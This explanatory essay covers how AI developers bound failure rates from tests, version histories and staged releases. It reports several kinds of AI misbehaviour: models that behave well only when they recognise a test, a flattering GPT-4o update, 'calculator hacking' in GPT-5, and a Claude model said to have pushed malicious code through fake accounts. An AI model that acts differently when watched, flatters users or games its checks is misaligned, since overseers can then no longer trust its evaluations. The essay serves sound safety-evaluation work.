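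OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes using fixed tests to measure known risks, monitoring and deployment simulation to show how models behave during training and use, and adversarial auditing to look for weaknesses under pressure. Deployment simulation comes closest to estimating a failure rate per query, but only for failures common enough to appear in the replayed traffic.

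### When the model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Suppose instead that a model never fails when it recognises a test prompt, and that it recognises a share t of them, however risky they are. This has the same effect as a judge that misses a share t of failures, so the zero-failure bound rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − t) × n)

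If the model recognises 99% of the 10,000 prompts, the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can corrupt many kinds of evidence at once. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test. Every result then comes from that one policy, so combining several tests can't provide more information than the policy contains.

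For example, suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising all tests and behaving well in them, and a safe model always passes. The dangerous model then has at least a 10% chance of passing, however many prompts, red teams and audits the developer adds. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at or above 0.1, so passing tests can't lower a 50% initial probability that the model is dangerous below about 9%. Doubt about independence limits confidence in the same way in conservative Bayesian inference.

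Models can tell many tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The real conversations it mislabelled often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

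GPT-5.2 was much less likely to bring up the possibility of a test unprompted. Its written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of runs on a collection of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The mentions in test runs were clustered, with a rate of 44% on one of the 15 test sets, which supplied most of the runs, and zero on eight others. An average over test sets can therefore hide a test set whose results are largely unusable.

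Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real situations was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

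There is also evidence of the more worrying effect. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that suppressed a model's internal representation of the difference between a test and a conversation. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

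The effects of improved training and test awareness can be hard to separate even after a detailed investigation. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about which explains the difference. The clean runs are good evidence of safety if the cause is improved training, but very weak evidence if it is test awareness.

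Deployment simulation reduces the problem because real conversations contain few signs of a test. The comparison of 5.1% with 5.4% is reassuring, but it covers only GPT-5.2 and the signs it detected. A more capable model might detect traces of the replay that GPT-5.2 missed, particularly in simulated tools.

### A model version is one draw

Flaws in a new model version reach every user of that version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and then had to roll it back. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

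Each past version is only one observation of how versions turn out. If ten versions in a row have had no serious flaw, and we treat them as independent draws from the same development process, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one has a serious flaw is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A uniform prior gives a best guess of one in 12, or about 8%. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 300 versions without a serious flaw, which is more versions than any company has released.

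Averaging over versions can be misleading too. If the next version handles a million queries a day and has an 8% chance of a flaw that makes it fail on one query in 1,000, and otherwise never fails, the expected number of failures is 80 a day. The actual number will be either about 1,000 a day or zero until someone changes the model.

Successive versions are not fully independent. A small update shares most of its training with the previous version and will probably keep most of its behaviour, good and bad, so the previous version is stronger evidence about the update than the count of ten versions suggests. But a version trained in a new way may differ so much that the ten earlier versions provide little evidence about it.

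The GPT-5 series gives some idea of how much can change between versions. Calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment, appeared in one of the three versions after GPT-5. Based on those three versions, the 95% interval for the chance that a new version brings a new kind of misalignment is about 1% to 91%. Across the disallowed-content categories, 14 of the 27 changes from one version to the next were increases. Thirteen of the 27 were at least 1.5-fold, and eight of those were increases.

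Rates often changed as much while a single version was in use as they did between versions, so new weights don't explain all of this variation. This may be because OpenAI changed the instructions it gives the model or because users changed what they asked. A record of safe use can therefore become weaker evidence of future safety even if the weights stay the same.

### When old evidence still counts

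Engineers who change a system would like to keep some of the evidence from before the change. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe work on self-driving cars that does this with conservative Bayesian inference. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use safe operation before a change to argue that the system is safe afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. Related work combines evidence from earlier operation with some prior confidence that the system has no faults, which helps most when the new version has had little use.

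In a simplified example, suppose long experience has convinced an assessor that the old model fails at most once in 100,000 queries. The target for the new model is at most one failure in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new model is no worse than the old one. Before any new tests, the assessor can claim at least 90% confidence that the new model meets the target. More data on the old model will never raise that minimum, because it depends on the assessor's confidence that the new model is no worse.

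The new model then passes 10,000 independent tests. It would do so about 90% of the time if it failed once in 100,000 queries, and about 37% of the time if it failed slightly more often than the target allows. The probability that it misses the target therefore falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.37 / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.90), or about 4%. After 30,000 clean tests it is below 1%. The old evidence saved some testing, but new tests were still needed to check whether the model had got worse.

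The assumption is easy to defend for some changes. If the developer adds a filter that can only block answers, harmful answers can't become more common on the same traffic. Retraining gives no such guarantee, as the 14 increases in 27 changes show. Those figures are for ordinary kinds of disallowed content. The rates of catastrophic failures may change more easily or less easily, and nobody has comparable data on them.

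Anthropic has used evidence from earlier models in its own safety arguments. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment.

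Four lines of evidence are stronger than one, but they could fail together. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, both the alignment assessment and any evidence from similar tests of earlier models are weaker. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with a sudden change in abilities or tendencies with scale, which would weaken the argument from earlier models even if every observation of them was correct.

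Outside review helps check such reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily add new observations. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find a bad argument, but an error in Anthropic's data would affect both the report and the review.

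### Releasing a new version in stages

A developer can also collect evidence about the new version itself by first giving it a small share of real traffic. If the users are chosen at random, the queries come from the deployment distribution, the tools are real, and there is no test for the model to recognise.

Suppose the new model in the running example first receives 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 queries a day. If a flaw affects one query in 1,000, and the developer takes a day to notice it and withdraw the model, about ten failures occur, compared with about 1,000 under a full release. If the flaw affects one query in a million, the same stage would have to last about 300 days to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Staged release therefore works well against flaws like the flattering update and poorly against very rare ones. It also can't show how the model will respond to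 a jailbreak that someone publishes after the final stage.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version for self-driving cars, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The developer calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited period and allows only as much use as that bound supports. After each period without failure, the developer can justify a longer one.

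A uniform prior gives a less conservative but simpler illustration. After n clean queries, the chance that the next m will also be clean is about n/(n + m). To keep this chance at 90%, each stage can be only a ninth as large as all the queries before it combined, so 10,000 clean test prompts would justify a first stage of about 1,100 queries. Reaching a total of a million queries would take 44 stages. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is only about 1%, the same as if the developer had released the model to everyone at once. The stages do change how many people are using the model when the first failure happens. The developer can then stop and fix the cause, which helps if the failure is merely serious but does little good if it is a catastrophe.

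OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (July 2026) describes a case in which an early stage worked as intended. OpenAI had given some employees monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sessions and restored limited access. Because the employees' work was not a random sample of what the public would ask, it could not be used to estimate the failure rate of a public release.
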